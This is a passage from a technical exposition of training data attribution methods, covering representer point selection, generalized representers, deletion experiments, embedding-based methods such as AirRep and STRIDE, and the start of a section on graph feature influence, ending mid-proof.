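Most neural classifiers end in a linear layer. Let $\phi_i$ be the feature vector that the earlier layers compute for training example $i$, and let $W$ be the last layer's weight matrix. The product $W\phi_i$ gives one score per class, the input to softmax. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, assumed that training minimises

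$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n L_i(W\phi_i) + \lambda \|W\|^2, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. They proved that at any stationary point, the scores for any input $t$ are

$$W\phi_t = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i \, \phi_i^\top \phi_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial (W\phi_i)} .$$

To prove it, set the gradient with respect to $W$ to zero. By the chain rule, this gives

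$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial (W\phi_i)} \, \phi_i^\top + 2\lambda W = 0 .$$

Solving for the $W$ in the penalty term gives $W = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i^\top$, and multiplying both sides by $\phi_t$ gives the result.

Each $\alpha_i$ is a vector with one entry per class. Yeh and colleagues call the product $\alpha_i \phi_i^\top \phi_t$ the representer value of example $i$ for input $t$. (Some later work, including the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, uses this term for $\alpha_i$ alone.) The product is large only when both the weight and the inner product between the two feature vectors are large.

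The proof uses only the gradient with respect to $W$, so the earlier layers can have any depth and form, and $W$ need not be a global minimum. But the penalty has to be the squared norm, because its derivative is proportional to $W$. The derivative of a penalty on absolute values, for example, keeps only the signs of the weights. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) extends the method to penalties of this kind by changing the kernel. If the last layer has an unpenalized offset, the sum gains a term that belongs to no training example. Schölkopf and colleagues covered the equivalent case for kernels in a second theorem.

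### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its share of that class's score is positive, and inhibitory if the share is negative. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sign of the weight is easy to work out. The entry of $\alpha_i$ for class $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i = j] - p_{ij}}{2\lambda n},$$

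where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$ for example $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = j]$ is 1 if $j$ is the example's label and 0 otherwise. The weight is positive for the example's own class and negative for every other class, and it grows with the model's error on the example. If the features come out of a ReLU, no inner product between them is negative. A training image of a zebra can then only raise the zebra score and lower the others.

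The strongest inhibitory examples for a class are images with features like the test image's but a different label. According to Yeh and colleagues, these examples help explain why a network did not choose a particular class, which is hard to learn from other methods based on training examples.

Pruthi and colleagues point out that an excitatory example isn't necessarily helpful. The shares explain a score whether or not the prediction is correct, so when the network misclassifies an image, the examples that are excitatory for the predicted class contribute to the mistake.

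### Shares and removals on three nodes

In the three-node example, the averaged features $z_1 = 2$ and $z_3 = 1$ take the place of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_3$, and the trained parameter is $\theta = 1/6$. The loss there is a sum of squared errors with a penalty of $\frac12\theta^2$, so the factor $2\lambda n$ equals 1 and each weight is simply the label minus the prediction:

$$\alpha_1 = 1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23, \qquad \alpha_3 = -1 - \tfrac16 = -\tfrac76 .$$

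The test node has $z_2 = 2$. Node 1 contributes $\frac23 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = \frac83$ to its prediction and node 3 contributes $-\frac76 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = -\frac73$, which add up to $f(2) = \frac13$. Node 1 is excitatory for the class +1 and node 3 is inhibitory. Their contributions are eight and seven times as large as the prediction in magnitude, but they nearly cancel.

The shares are much larger than the effects of retraining without each label:

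| | Node 1's label | Node 3's label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $f(2)$ | 8/3 | −7/3 |
| $f(2)$ minus that share | −7/3 | 8/3 |
| $f(2)$ after retraining without the label | −1 | 4/5 |

Removing node 1's label lowers the prediction by 4/3, half of node 1's share. Removing node 3's label raises it by 7/15, a fifth of the magnitude of node 3's share. The drop from removing node 1's label differs from node 1's share because the model then fits node 3 better, which shrinks node 3's weight from −7/6 to −1/2. Node 3's share is then −1, which is the whole prediction.

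The influence function's estimates, −4/9 and 7/18, are the two shares divided by 6, with their signs reversed. An influence function divides by the full curvature of the training loss, here 6, which includes the curvature of the other label's loss term. A representer value divides only by the penalty's curvature, here 1.

### Refitting a model trained without the penalty

Many networks were trained without a squared penalty on the last layer, or stopped training before they reached a stationary point. Retraining with the penalty could produce a network that behaves differently, and its shares would not explain the original network's predictions. Yeh and colleagues therefore freeze the earlier layers and refit only the last one, under a squared penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs instead of the labels. For a softmax classifier, the loss is the cross-entropy between the old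 and new probabilities. This problem is convex in the last layer's weights, and the original weights are a good starting point. A smaller penalty keeps the new outputs closer to the old ones but can take longer to converge.

To check the procedure, Yeh and colleagues refitted VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10. They added up the shares for each image and compared the result with the network's actual output. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the calculation took less than a minute.

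Refitting also changes what the weights measure. If the three-node model had been trained with no penalty, it would have $\theta = 1/5$ and predict 2/5 at node 1 and 1/5 at node 3. Refitting to those predictions with the penalty $\frac12\theta^2$ gives $\theta = 1/6$ and $f(2) = 1/3$, as before. But each weight is now the old prediction minus the new one, which is 1/15 for node 1 and 1/30 for node 3. These nodes contribute 4/15 and 1/15 to $f(2)$, respectively.

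Node 3 has changed from strongly inhibitory to slightly excitatory, although the model's parameter and prediction are the same. The calculation now uses the unpenalised model's output for node 3, which was positive, instead of the node's label, −1. The sign can reverse because this model fits node 3 so badly. A network that fits its training labels well gives outputs close to them, so the signs should usually match those the labels would give.

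### The 2018 experiments

Yeh and colleagues first tested whether the weights could be used to find wrong labels. They trained a logistic regression to separate cars from horses in CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the training labels, which left a test accuracy of only 55%. They then simulated checking the training images in order of weight, correcting any wrong labels and retraining the model. Ordering by weight uncovered about as many wrong labels as ordering by influence functions and led to higher test accuracy. Both methods beat a random order.

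The result provides little evidence about how well the method explains individual predictions. In logistic regression, the size of the weight depends only on how far the predicted probability is from the label, so this ranking is identical to ranking by loss and does not use the similarity between examples. Nautiyal later found that gradient size alone detects mislabelled examples as well as gradient attribution does, which is consistent with this interpretation.

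The other main experiment used Animals with Attributes, a set of animal photographs, and a ResNet-50 network with a test accuracy above 90%. The network misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for the antelope class. Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as that other animal. Yeh and colleagues concluded that training on such labels had caused the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears beside a larger object. They suggested allowing several labels per image or removing the confusing ones. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining with one of these changes.

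The decomposition can also help explain which pixels matter. Since it holds for every test input, one can differentiate both sides with respect to the pixels. The usual map of a network's sensitivity to each pixel then becomes a weighted sum of maps, one for each training example. In one example, the map for a test image of a zebra focused mainly on the face. The training image with the clearest facial features contributed a map with the same focus, while the maps from less distinct images put more weight on the background.

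Speed was the method's clearest advantage. These are average times in seconds for scoring every training image against one test image, measured on 50 random test images per dataset:

| Dataset | Influence function | Refitting (once only) | Representer values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267.08 | 7.09 | 0.10 |
| Animals with Attributes | 172.71 | 12.41 | 0.19 |

The influence function times for CIFAR-10 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds, and they were measured with solvers from 2018. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes a later algorithm that makes influence functions 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, which would remove most of the gap.

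The influence of every training image was exactly zero for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the training images could not be ranked. For roughly 200 more, the largest influence was below $10^{-28}$. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to measuring influence on the test loss, which is nearly flat where the network is confident and correct. Representer values avoid this problem because they divide up the score, which is large for a confident prediction. But an influence function can also target the score, so the zeros come partly from choosing the loss.

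### Objections and replies

The method attributes a prediction only through the last layer, which can miss some effects of training data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes several attacks that planted harmful training data, some of which were clearly visible in a network's last layer and others only in its first, even though the architecture and dataset were the same. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh himself argued against relying on the last layer. His argument is that gradients from different examples can cancel, leaving a parameter almost unchanged, so scores based on that parameter overstate each example's influence. The paper recommends the word-embedding layer at the bottom of a language model instead, but applies this to TracIn because the representer method is designed for the last layer.

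*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the argument about cancellation. It proves that including parameters with high cancellation can improve influence estimates, and concludes that cancellation is an unreliable guide to choosing a layer. This weakens one reason for avoiding the last layer, but it does not extend the representer method to other layers. Yeh and colleagues noted in 2018 that their theorem also applies to a hidden layer if one treats the network up to that layer as the whole model, but the shares then add up to the hidden layer's values instead of the prediction. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) splits the prediction itself and allows other kernels, including ones that use all the parameters.

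A related problem is that the decomposition takes the features as given, although the same training examples shaped them. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) provides evidence of how much this leaves out. It scores the memorisation of a training example by how much more likely the model is to predict its label correctly when the example is in the training set. When a ResNet-50 was fully trained on CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had scores above 0.25. The number fell to 38 when only a linear layer was retrained on features from an already trained network, because most of the memorisation was already in the features. Retraining the last layer still revealed 457 pairs in which a training image strongly affected the prediction for a test image, but the influence estimates differed greatly from those for the full network. A training image can therefore have a small share of a deep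 network's prediction even if it helped shape the features behind that prediction.

The weights also depend on the penalty. If the penalty in the three-node example were a tenth as strong, training on the labels would give a prediction of 0.39 instead of 0.33, but the shares would grow from 2.7 and −2.3 to 24.3 and −23.9. The refitted shares change less, from 0.27 and 0.07 to 0.31 and 0.08. Refitted networks can be sensitive too. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) found that the top three training images for one CIFAR-10 test image changed as the penalty varied between 0.00001 and 0.1. They therefore question whether the shares explain the original network or the refitted one. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that the method could count as "intrinsic", meaning part of the model's design, because it requires a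 penalised last layer.

The shares add up to the prediction only at a stationary point. If training on three nodes had stopped at $\theta = 0.1$, the prediction would be 0.2, but the formula would give shares of 3.2 and −2.2, which add up to 1. Ordinary training rarely brings the last layer close enough to a stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues finish training with a more precise optimiser. Pruthi and colleagues object that this step is complex and uses a lot of memory.

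Sui and colleagues also found that test images in the same predicted class receive nearly identical explanations. For example, four CIFAR-10 images had the same top three training images in the same order. Test images of one class have similar features, so the training examples' weights and features largely determine the ranking. This weakens the antelope result, because the four training images shared by all 12 errors may partly reflect the method's tendency to give similar explanations within a class.

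Their alternative drops the penalty. It moves the last layer's weights a short distance away from the trained values, then expresses the trained values as a single Newton-like step back. Each training example's contribution is its part of that step plus an equal share of the nearby model's prediction. Each contribution includes the inverse Hessian of the last layer, so the result closely resembles an influence function restricted to that layer. In tests on CIFAR-10, the explanations differed between images of the same class and hardly changed with the size of the initial move. The variant also found about 60 more mislabelled images than the original method after checking 40% of the training set, an improvement of 3%.

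Pruthi and colleagues point out another limitation, that the method explains the score and not the loss. The loss is a nonlinear function of all the scores, so shares of the scores don't add up to shares of the loss. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding which examples made the model less accurate. This limitation matters less when the question is why the model favoured a class, because the score is then the natural quantity to explain.

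### What the method costs

Once the last layer is at a stationary point, a query needs no gradients through the network. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes the method as several orders of magnitude faster than influence functions and TracIn. With $n$ training examples, the costs are:

| Method | Preparation | Query | Storage | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer point selection | Refit the last layer, unless it is already at a penalised stationary point; run the network once on all training inputs | Run the network once on the test input, then take $n$ inner products | None required; optionally, a feature vector and a weight vector per example | Final parameters and training data |
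| Sui and colleagues' variant | Take one gradient step; compute gradients and the inverse Hessian for the last layer | The same | The same | Final parameters and training data |

Neither version needs checkpoints or any other record of training. Storing the features makes repeated queries fast and is usually practical. Storing the 2,048 features that enter ResNet-50's last layer for each of 50,000 images takes about 100 million numbers, or 0.4 gigabytes at 32 bits each.

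## Weight times similarity as a general form of attribution

A representer value is a training example's weight multiplied by its similarity to the test input. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar show that influence functions also have this form, and that any attribution method meeting certain conditions must have it. They call methods of this form generalized representers. The weight measures how much the example matters to the model as a whole and is the same for every test input, while the similarity links the example to a particular prediction.

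### The axioms and the theorem

Tsai and colleagues start from six axioms. Let $\phi(i \to x)$ be the part of the prediction at input $x$ that a method attributes to training example $i$.

- Efficiency: the attributions for a test input add up to the prediction.
- Self-explanation: an example with zero attribution for its own prediction has zero attribution for every other prediction.
- Symmetric zero: if $\phi(i \to j)$ is zero, so is $\phi(j \to i)$, provided that both examples have nonzero attributions for their own predictions.
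- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the attributions around a closed loop of training examples gives the same result in both directions.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the test input changes the attributions only slightly.
- Irreducibility: for any set of training examples, the matrix of their attributions to one another has a determinant of at least zero.

The theorem leaves out efficiency. A method satisfies the other five axioms exactly when

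$$\phi(i \to x) = \alpha_i \, K(x_i, x)$$

for some weights $\alpha_i$ and some continuous kernel $K$. Adding efficiency then requires the weights and kernel to reproduce the model's predictions. If they can't do so exactly, Tsai and colleagues use the closest function that the kernel allows.

The weights come from the symmetric cycle axiom. A kernel is symmetric, so if attributions have the product form, the ratio of $\phi(i \to j)$ to $\phi(j \to i)$ is $\alpha_i / \alpha_j$. The proof uses these ratios to recover the weights. It gives one example a weight of 1, follows a chain of nonzero attributions to any other example, and multiplies the ratios along the chain to get that example's weight. The cycle axiom ensures that all chains to the same example give the same weight. Dividing each $\phi(i \to j)$ by $\alpha_i$ leaves a symmetric function, and continuity and irreducibility make that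 function a kernel.

The irreducibility axiom is too strict as printed. It applies to sets of one example, so it forbids a negative attribution for an example's own prediction. In the three-node example, node 3's label contributes $-7/6$ to the prediction at node 3, so representer values violate the axiom even though the theorem allows negative weights. Dividing the weights out of the attributions before applying the condition would solve the problem.

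### Testing the axioms on TracIn

The reason for requiring the symmetric cycle axiom is less clear than the reasons for requiring efficiency and continuity. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law. One test of the axiom is whether any sensible method violates it, and TracIn, which sums effects over saved checkpoints, can violate it.

Suppose there are three training examples, A, B and C, and two checkpoints with a step size of 1. At the first checkpoint, every pair has a similarity of 1 and the model's prediction is 1 below the label for each example. At the second, the model fits B exactly but is still 1 below the label for A, and C's similarity to both A and B is 0. For the attribution from A to B, TracIn multiplies A's error by the pair's similarity at each checkpoint and adds the results. This gives $\phi(A \to B) = 1 + 1 = 2$ and $\phi(B \to A) = 1 + 0 = 1$, and all the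 other attributions between different examples are 1. The product of the attributions around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 2, but the product in the opposite direction is 1.

TracIn can break the self-explanation axiom too. Suppose the model's prediction for a training example is 1 too low at the first checkpoint and 1 too high at the second, while the example's similarity to itself stays at 1, so the two contributions to its own prediction cancel. If its similarity to a test input grows from 0 to 1 between the checkpoints, its attribution for that input is still −1.

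Neither result looks like a mistake. In the second case, the example did push the test prediction down late in training. The axioms fail because the network's measure of similarity changed as it learned, while the theorem allows only one kernel. The axioms are therefore not neutral requirements that every good attribution method should meet. Tsai and colleagues describe TracIn as an extension of their framework to several kernels.

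With a linear model, the kernel never changes, so the difficulty disappears. In the three-node example, summing step size times error over the two checkpoints used earlier gives weights of 0.167 for node 1 and −0.217 for node 3. Multiplying these weights by the fixed similarities gives 0.67 and −0.43, the same scores as TracIn gives.

### How known methods fit the form

For a model with a single output $f$, the chain rule splits the gradient of a training example's loss into two factors:

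$$\nabla L_i = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(x_i)} \, \nabla f(x_i).$$

The first factor is a number that depends only on the training example. The second is a vector, and comparing it with the corresponding vector for the test input gives a kernel. Using the plain inner product gives the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which compares two inputs by the model's parameter gradients at them. Putting the inverse Hessian between the two gradients gives the kernel of influence functions:

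$$K_{\text{NTK}}(x, x') = \nabla f(x)^\top \nabla f(x'), \qquad K_{\text{inf}}(x, x') = \nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla f(x').$$

The second is a true kernel only if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, which usually requires damping in a deep network. Representer points use a third kernel, the inner product of last-layer features.

Tsai and colleagues consider three ways to compute the weights:

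- The surrogate derivative comes from fitting a kernel model to the network's outputs and taking the derivative of the fitting loss at each example. Representer points use this.
- The target derivative is the derivative of the original training loss, evaluated for the finished network. Influence functions use this, and it requires no fitting.
- The tracked weight adds up the loss derivative, multiplied by the step size, each time training uses the example.

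All of these derivatives are negated, so with squared error the target derivative is the label minus the prediction. TracIn multiplies a target derivative by an NTK at every checkpoint and sums the products. The three-node example shows how much the results can differ. The attributions here measure the effect of having a label, so they have the opposite sign to the effects of removing it.

| Measure | Weights (nodes 1, 3) | Kernel | Attributions for $f(2)$ | Sum |
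|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer values | 2/3, −7/6 | $z_i z_2$ | 8/3, −7/3 | 1/3 |
| TracIn, two checkpoints | 0.167, −0.217 | $z_i z_2$ | 0.67, −0.43 | 0.23 |
| Influence function | 2/3, −7/6 | $z_i z_2 / 6$ | 4/9, −7/18 | 1/18 |
| Retraining without the label | 2, −7/5 | $z_i z_2 / 6$ | 4/3, −7/15 | 13/15 |

The exact effects of retraining also have the product form here. They equal the influence function's estimates divided by $1 - h$, and the training example's leverage $h$ is the same for every test example, so the correction becomes part of the weight. A training example's share of a prediction and the effect of removing that example can therefore have the same form, and satisfying the axioms doesn't determine which of them a method measures. In this table, only the representer values add up to the prediction.

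### Adding up to the prediction does not fix the shares

Requiring the shares to add up still leaves many possibilities. The three-node model's parameter is $\theta = 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_3$ in terms of the weights, so any weights with $2\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 = 1/6$ reproduce all its predictions. The representer weights, 2/3 and −7/6, do this. So do the labels divided by 6, which are 1/6 and −1/6:

$$\tfrac16 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 + \left(-\tfrac16\right) \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13 .$$

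Node 1's share is now 2/3 instead of 8/3, and node 3's is −1/3 instead of −7/3. These weights are as natural as the representer weights, because solving the training problem directly gives $\theta = \frac16 (z_1 y_1 + z_3 y_3)$, in which each label appears with a factor of 1/6. The new shares also measure each label's effect on the prediction. If node 1's label were 0 instead of +1, retraining would lower $f(2)$ by exactly 2/3.

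The two weight vectors differ by $v = (1/2, -1)$. The kernel matrix of the two training nodes sends $v$ to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is possible because each node has only one feature, so the matrix has rank one. Adding $t$ times $v$ to the label-based weights makes node 1's share $2/3 + 2t$ and node 3's share $-1/3 - 2t$. Node 1's share can therefore take any value while the total stays at 1/3.

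Tsai and colleagues prove the general version. Any two sets of weights that solve their fitting problem differ by a vector that the kernel matrix sends to zero. Adding such a vector leaves the prediction unchanged at every possible input, so no test data can determine which weights are right. Tsai and colleagues choose the surrogate derivative because it measures how sensitive the loss is to each prediction.

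The choice of weights can decide whether a label gets any credit. Suppose node 1's label were −1. Training would give $\theta = -1/2$, which fits that label exactly and predicts $f(2) = -1$. Node 3's label alone produces the same $\theta$, so removing node 1's label would change nothing, and node 1's representer weight is zero. But using the labels divided by 6 as weights still gives node 1 a share of −2/3, twice as large as node 3's. Both sets of shares satisfy the self-explanation axiom, since it applies only to an example that has zero attribution for itself.

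The last layer of a large network leaves the same freedom in choosing the weights. With 50,000 training images and 2,048 features per image, there are at least 47,952 independent ways to change the images' weights without affecting any prediction. An NTK can remove this freedom if the network has more parameters than training examples, but the shares still depend on the choice of kernel.

### Deletion tests from 2023

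The axioms don't determine the weights or the kernel, so Tsai and colleagues compared the options by experiment. They trained small convolutional networks on four two-class problems: the digits 1 and 5 from MNIST, airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, toxic and non-toxic comments, and world and sports news from AGnews. Each class had 5,000 or 6,000 training examples.

For each test input, a method ranked the training examples, and the experimenters deleted those with the most negative attributions, up to 10% of the training set in steps of 2%. They retrained the network at each step. The result is the average rise in the test input's score over these steps, so higher is better. It covers 500 test cases per image dataset, from 50 networks with different random starts, and 2,000 per text dataset.

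| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Tracked weights, final NTK | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Tracked weights, influence kernel | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

Representer points did about as well as influence functions on MNIST but much worse on CIFAR-10. The comparison on text is less informative because the influence functions and influence kernel used only the last layer, while more than 90% of the text networks' 1.6 million parameters were in the input word embeddings.

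The experiments also help separate the effects of the weights and the kernel. These are the scores for four combinations on the image datasets:

| Weights | Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate derivative | Last layer | 2.51 | 1.65 |
| Surrogate derivative | Final NTK | 1.88 | 2.27 |
| Tracked | Last layer | 3.44 | 2.26 |
| Tracked | Final NTK | 3.52 | 3.26 |

Tracked weights were better with both kernels on both datasets. Target derivatives scored 2.41 and 2.81 with the final NTK, between the other two weightings. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens once training has converged, so its final derivatives contain little information. Including all the layers in the kernel clearly helped on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

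The score also depended on which stage of training the kernel came from. With tracked weights on CIFAR-10, an NTK from the untrained network scored 1.35, one from halfway through training 2.67, and one from the end 3.26. For these networks, collecting the weights throughout training and measuring similarity at the end worked best.

Tracking also needs little storage, since it keeps one running total per training example and no checkpoints. Surrogate derivatives with the NTK require the gradients of all the training examples, which would be about 19 billion numbers for each text problem. Tsai and colleagues skipped that combination for text. Deletion tests take a lot of computation in any case. The tests on images required 11,000 retrainings and about four days on four GPUs.

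The tests measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing a group of examples. A representer value is a share of a prediction, so a low score on these tests does not make the decomposition wrong, but it is a reason not to use the shares to choose which examples to remove. The networks were also tiny, with about 95,000 parameters for images, and separated only two classes.

### Similarity without a weight

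Some methods drop the weight and use similarity alone. They turn each training example and test input into a vector, called an embedding, and treat the training examples nearest to the test input as the most influential. This is fast, but it can lose information about the labels. In the three-node example, node 1 has a similarity of 4 to node 2, and node 3 has a similarity of 2. Changing node 1's label from +1 to −1 would move the prediction from 1/3 to −1 but leave both similarities unchanged. Methods for language models avoid part of this problem by embedding the desired response together with the prompt.

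Ordinary embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together, which is not the same as predicting what a model will learn from them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, therefore trained embeddings specifically for attribution. Their method, AirRep, learns from the results of actual training runs:

1. Draw many random subsets of 1,000 training examples and fine-tune a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on each.
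2. Record the loss of every resulting model on a set of held-out examples.
3. For each held-out example, compare pairs of subsets, and train the embeddings to give a higher score to the subset that led to the lower loss.

This took 10,000 subsets in total. Training is noisy, so AirRep ignores pairs with nearly equal losses.

Most methods estimate the effect of a group by adding up the scores of its examples. AirRep instead takes a weighted average of the examples' embeddings, with much more weight on those that have strong positive or negative scores for the test input. If two examples have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the group's score is 1.76, compared with a plain average of 1. AirRep's group score is not a generalized representer because these weights depend on the test input and on the other examples in the group.

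Sun and colleagues tested the method with the linear datamodeling score, which they reported as the correlation with retraining multiplied by 100. LoGra, the best of the gradient methods, is a compressed form of influence functions.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |
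| LoGra | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
| Same embedding model before AirRep training | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |

AirRep's lead over LoGra comes almost entirely from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, and SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. On FLAN and Tulu, two broader collections of instructions, the methods score nearly the same. The best average correlation is only 0.26.

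Training the embeddings raised the average from 7.65 to 19.82, slightly above LoGra, and the weighted averaging added the remaining 6.41. Adding similar averaging to LoGra helped only marginally, so the averaging seems to work well only when the embeddings are trained with it.

Once trained, AirRep needs about 80 times less computation than LoGra and 48 times less storage. For a million training examples, its embeddings take about 1.5 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, compared with 74 gigabytes for LoGra. The embeddings trained on the small model were also comparable to the best gradient methods when used for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

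However, AirRep saves computation only after it has processed enough examples to make up for its training. Sun and colleagues calculate that AirRep and LoGra use the same total computation, 5.6 GPU hours, at about 475,000 examples. With 24 GPU hours, AirRep can process more than 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. But this calculation uses a reduced AirRep, which was trained on about 100,000 examples and only matches a smaller version of LoGra. The full AirRep was trained on 10 million, so if someone had to retrain it for each new task, it would have to process far more examples before it saved any computation.

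In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) object that methods based on representations, including AirRep, lack the causal grounding of retraining. The objection applies to ordinary embeddings but is weaker against AirRep, which learned from thousands of training runs. Their method, STRIDE, learns a small correction to a fixed model's outputs for each of many random subsets of the training data. Each correction improves predictions on the examples in its subset and changes other predictions as little as possible. To explain a test prediction, STRIDE applies each correction, measures the change in loss, and then searches for a small set of training examples that accounts for these changes.

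In the largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million examples. This gives 1,000 equations with one unknown score per example, so the solution is again far from unique. STRIDE resolves this by assuming that only a few examples matter to each prediction. Dagli and colleagues report the highest linear datamodeling score on language-model pretraining, at more than 12 times the speed of the strongest competing methods. The corrections imitate training on a subset without retraining any models, so their causal grounding depends on how accurate the imitation is.

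### Whether the methods agree

If gradients and similarities measured the same thing, a similarity search could replace a gradient method that needs more compute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tests this by comparing 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate embedding models and overlap in wording. The tests cover seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five tasks. For each of the 35 combinations of model and task, Schoenegger and Roth applied every method to the same 1,000 random documents.

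Methods from the same family tended to order the documents similarly, though their full rankings agreed only moderately. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This pattern varied little across models and tasks.

Schoenegger and Roth also tried to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only predictions between wording and embedding methods had an accuracy above 0.65. They recommend choosing a substitute method from the same family, for example when filtering documents before applying a slower method.

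Some pairs of gradient methods had high prediction accuracy even though their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this as evidence that a low correlation does not necessarily rule out a method as a substitute. But they fit a separate one-feature classifier for each test input, and such a classifier can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 0.75 then implies a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.5 or −0.5 for that input. If the average is still near zero, the two methods probably agree on some inputs and give opposite orders on others, which would make substitution risky.

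The nearest documents help explain the differences between families. Matching by wording often found repeated prompt templates. Gradients and embeddings found examples with a similar structure or type of response, and sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. The comparison did not include retraining, so it doesn't show which family is more accurate.

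### Resemblance and causation

A similarity score doesn't depend on whether the model trained on the text, so an article that was never in the training data can resemble an output as closely as the one the model learned from. In a generalized representer, the weight distinguishes the two, because an example that training never used has a tracked weight of zero.

Some developers accept this limit and claim only similarity. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model that can retrieve training examples whose representations are similar to that of its output. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they do not claim that the retrieved examples influenced the model. They require only that the comparison use the same internal representations that feed the model's predictions, so that the results reflect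 similarity as the model represents it.

Whether similarity is enough for attribution depends on the purpose. A reader checking a fact may need only a reliable text that supports it, but a writer seeking payment for the use of a book needs evidence that the model used it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution broadly as acknowledging that a model in some way used a work to produce an output. Under that definition, a similar document is at most a candidate for attribution, because similarity alone does not show that the model used it.

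## How much one node's features affect another node's representation

Feature influence measures how far one node's representation moves when another node's input features change slightly, with the trained parameters fixed.

### The influence score and distribution

Let $h_x^{(k)}$ be the representation of node $x$ after $k$ layers and $h_y^{(0)}$ the input features of node $y$. The Jacobian $\partial h_x^{(k)} / \partial h_y^{(0)}$ is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of the first vector with respect to every entry of the second. Xu and colleagues add up the absolute values of its entries to get an influence score, then normalise the scores to get the influence distribution of $x$:

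$$I(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial [h_x^{(k)}]_i}{\partial [h_y^{(0)}]_j} \right|, \qquad I_x(y) = \frac{I(x,y)}{\sum_z I(x,z)} .$$

In the three-node example, $z_2 = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3$, so each derivative is 1/3 and node 2 has the influence distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Using the prediction $\theta z_2$ instead would multiply every derivative by $\theta = 1/6$ and leave the distribution unchanged. Node 2's feature is 0 and adds nothing to $z_2$, yet it has as much influence as node 1's feature of 4, because a derivative measures sensitivity to a change in a feature rather than the contribution of its current value.

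Xu and colleagues relate the score to statistical influence functions, but it does not involve removing training data or computing a Hessian. Removing node 1's label and retraining would change $\theta$ from 1/6 to −1/2, but node 2's influence distribution would still be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

### Why the distribution follows a random walk

A random walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. With self-loops, it can also stay where it is. Xu and colleagues proved that for a $k$-layer graph convolutional network that averages over neighbours, the expected influence distribution of $x$ is the distribution of the endpoint of a $k$-step random walk from $x$. The theorem assumes that all paths through the network's units are active with the same probability $\rho$.

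The proof starts from a single layer,

$$h_x^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( W_l \, \frac{1}{d_x} \sum_{u \in N(x)} h_u^{(l-1)} \Big),$$

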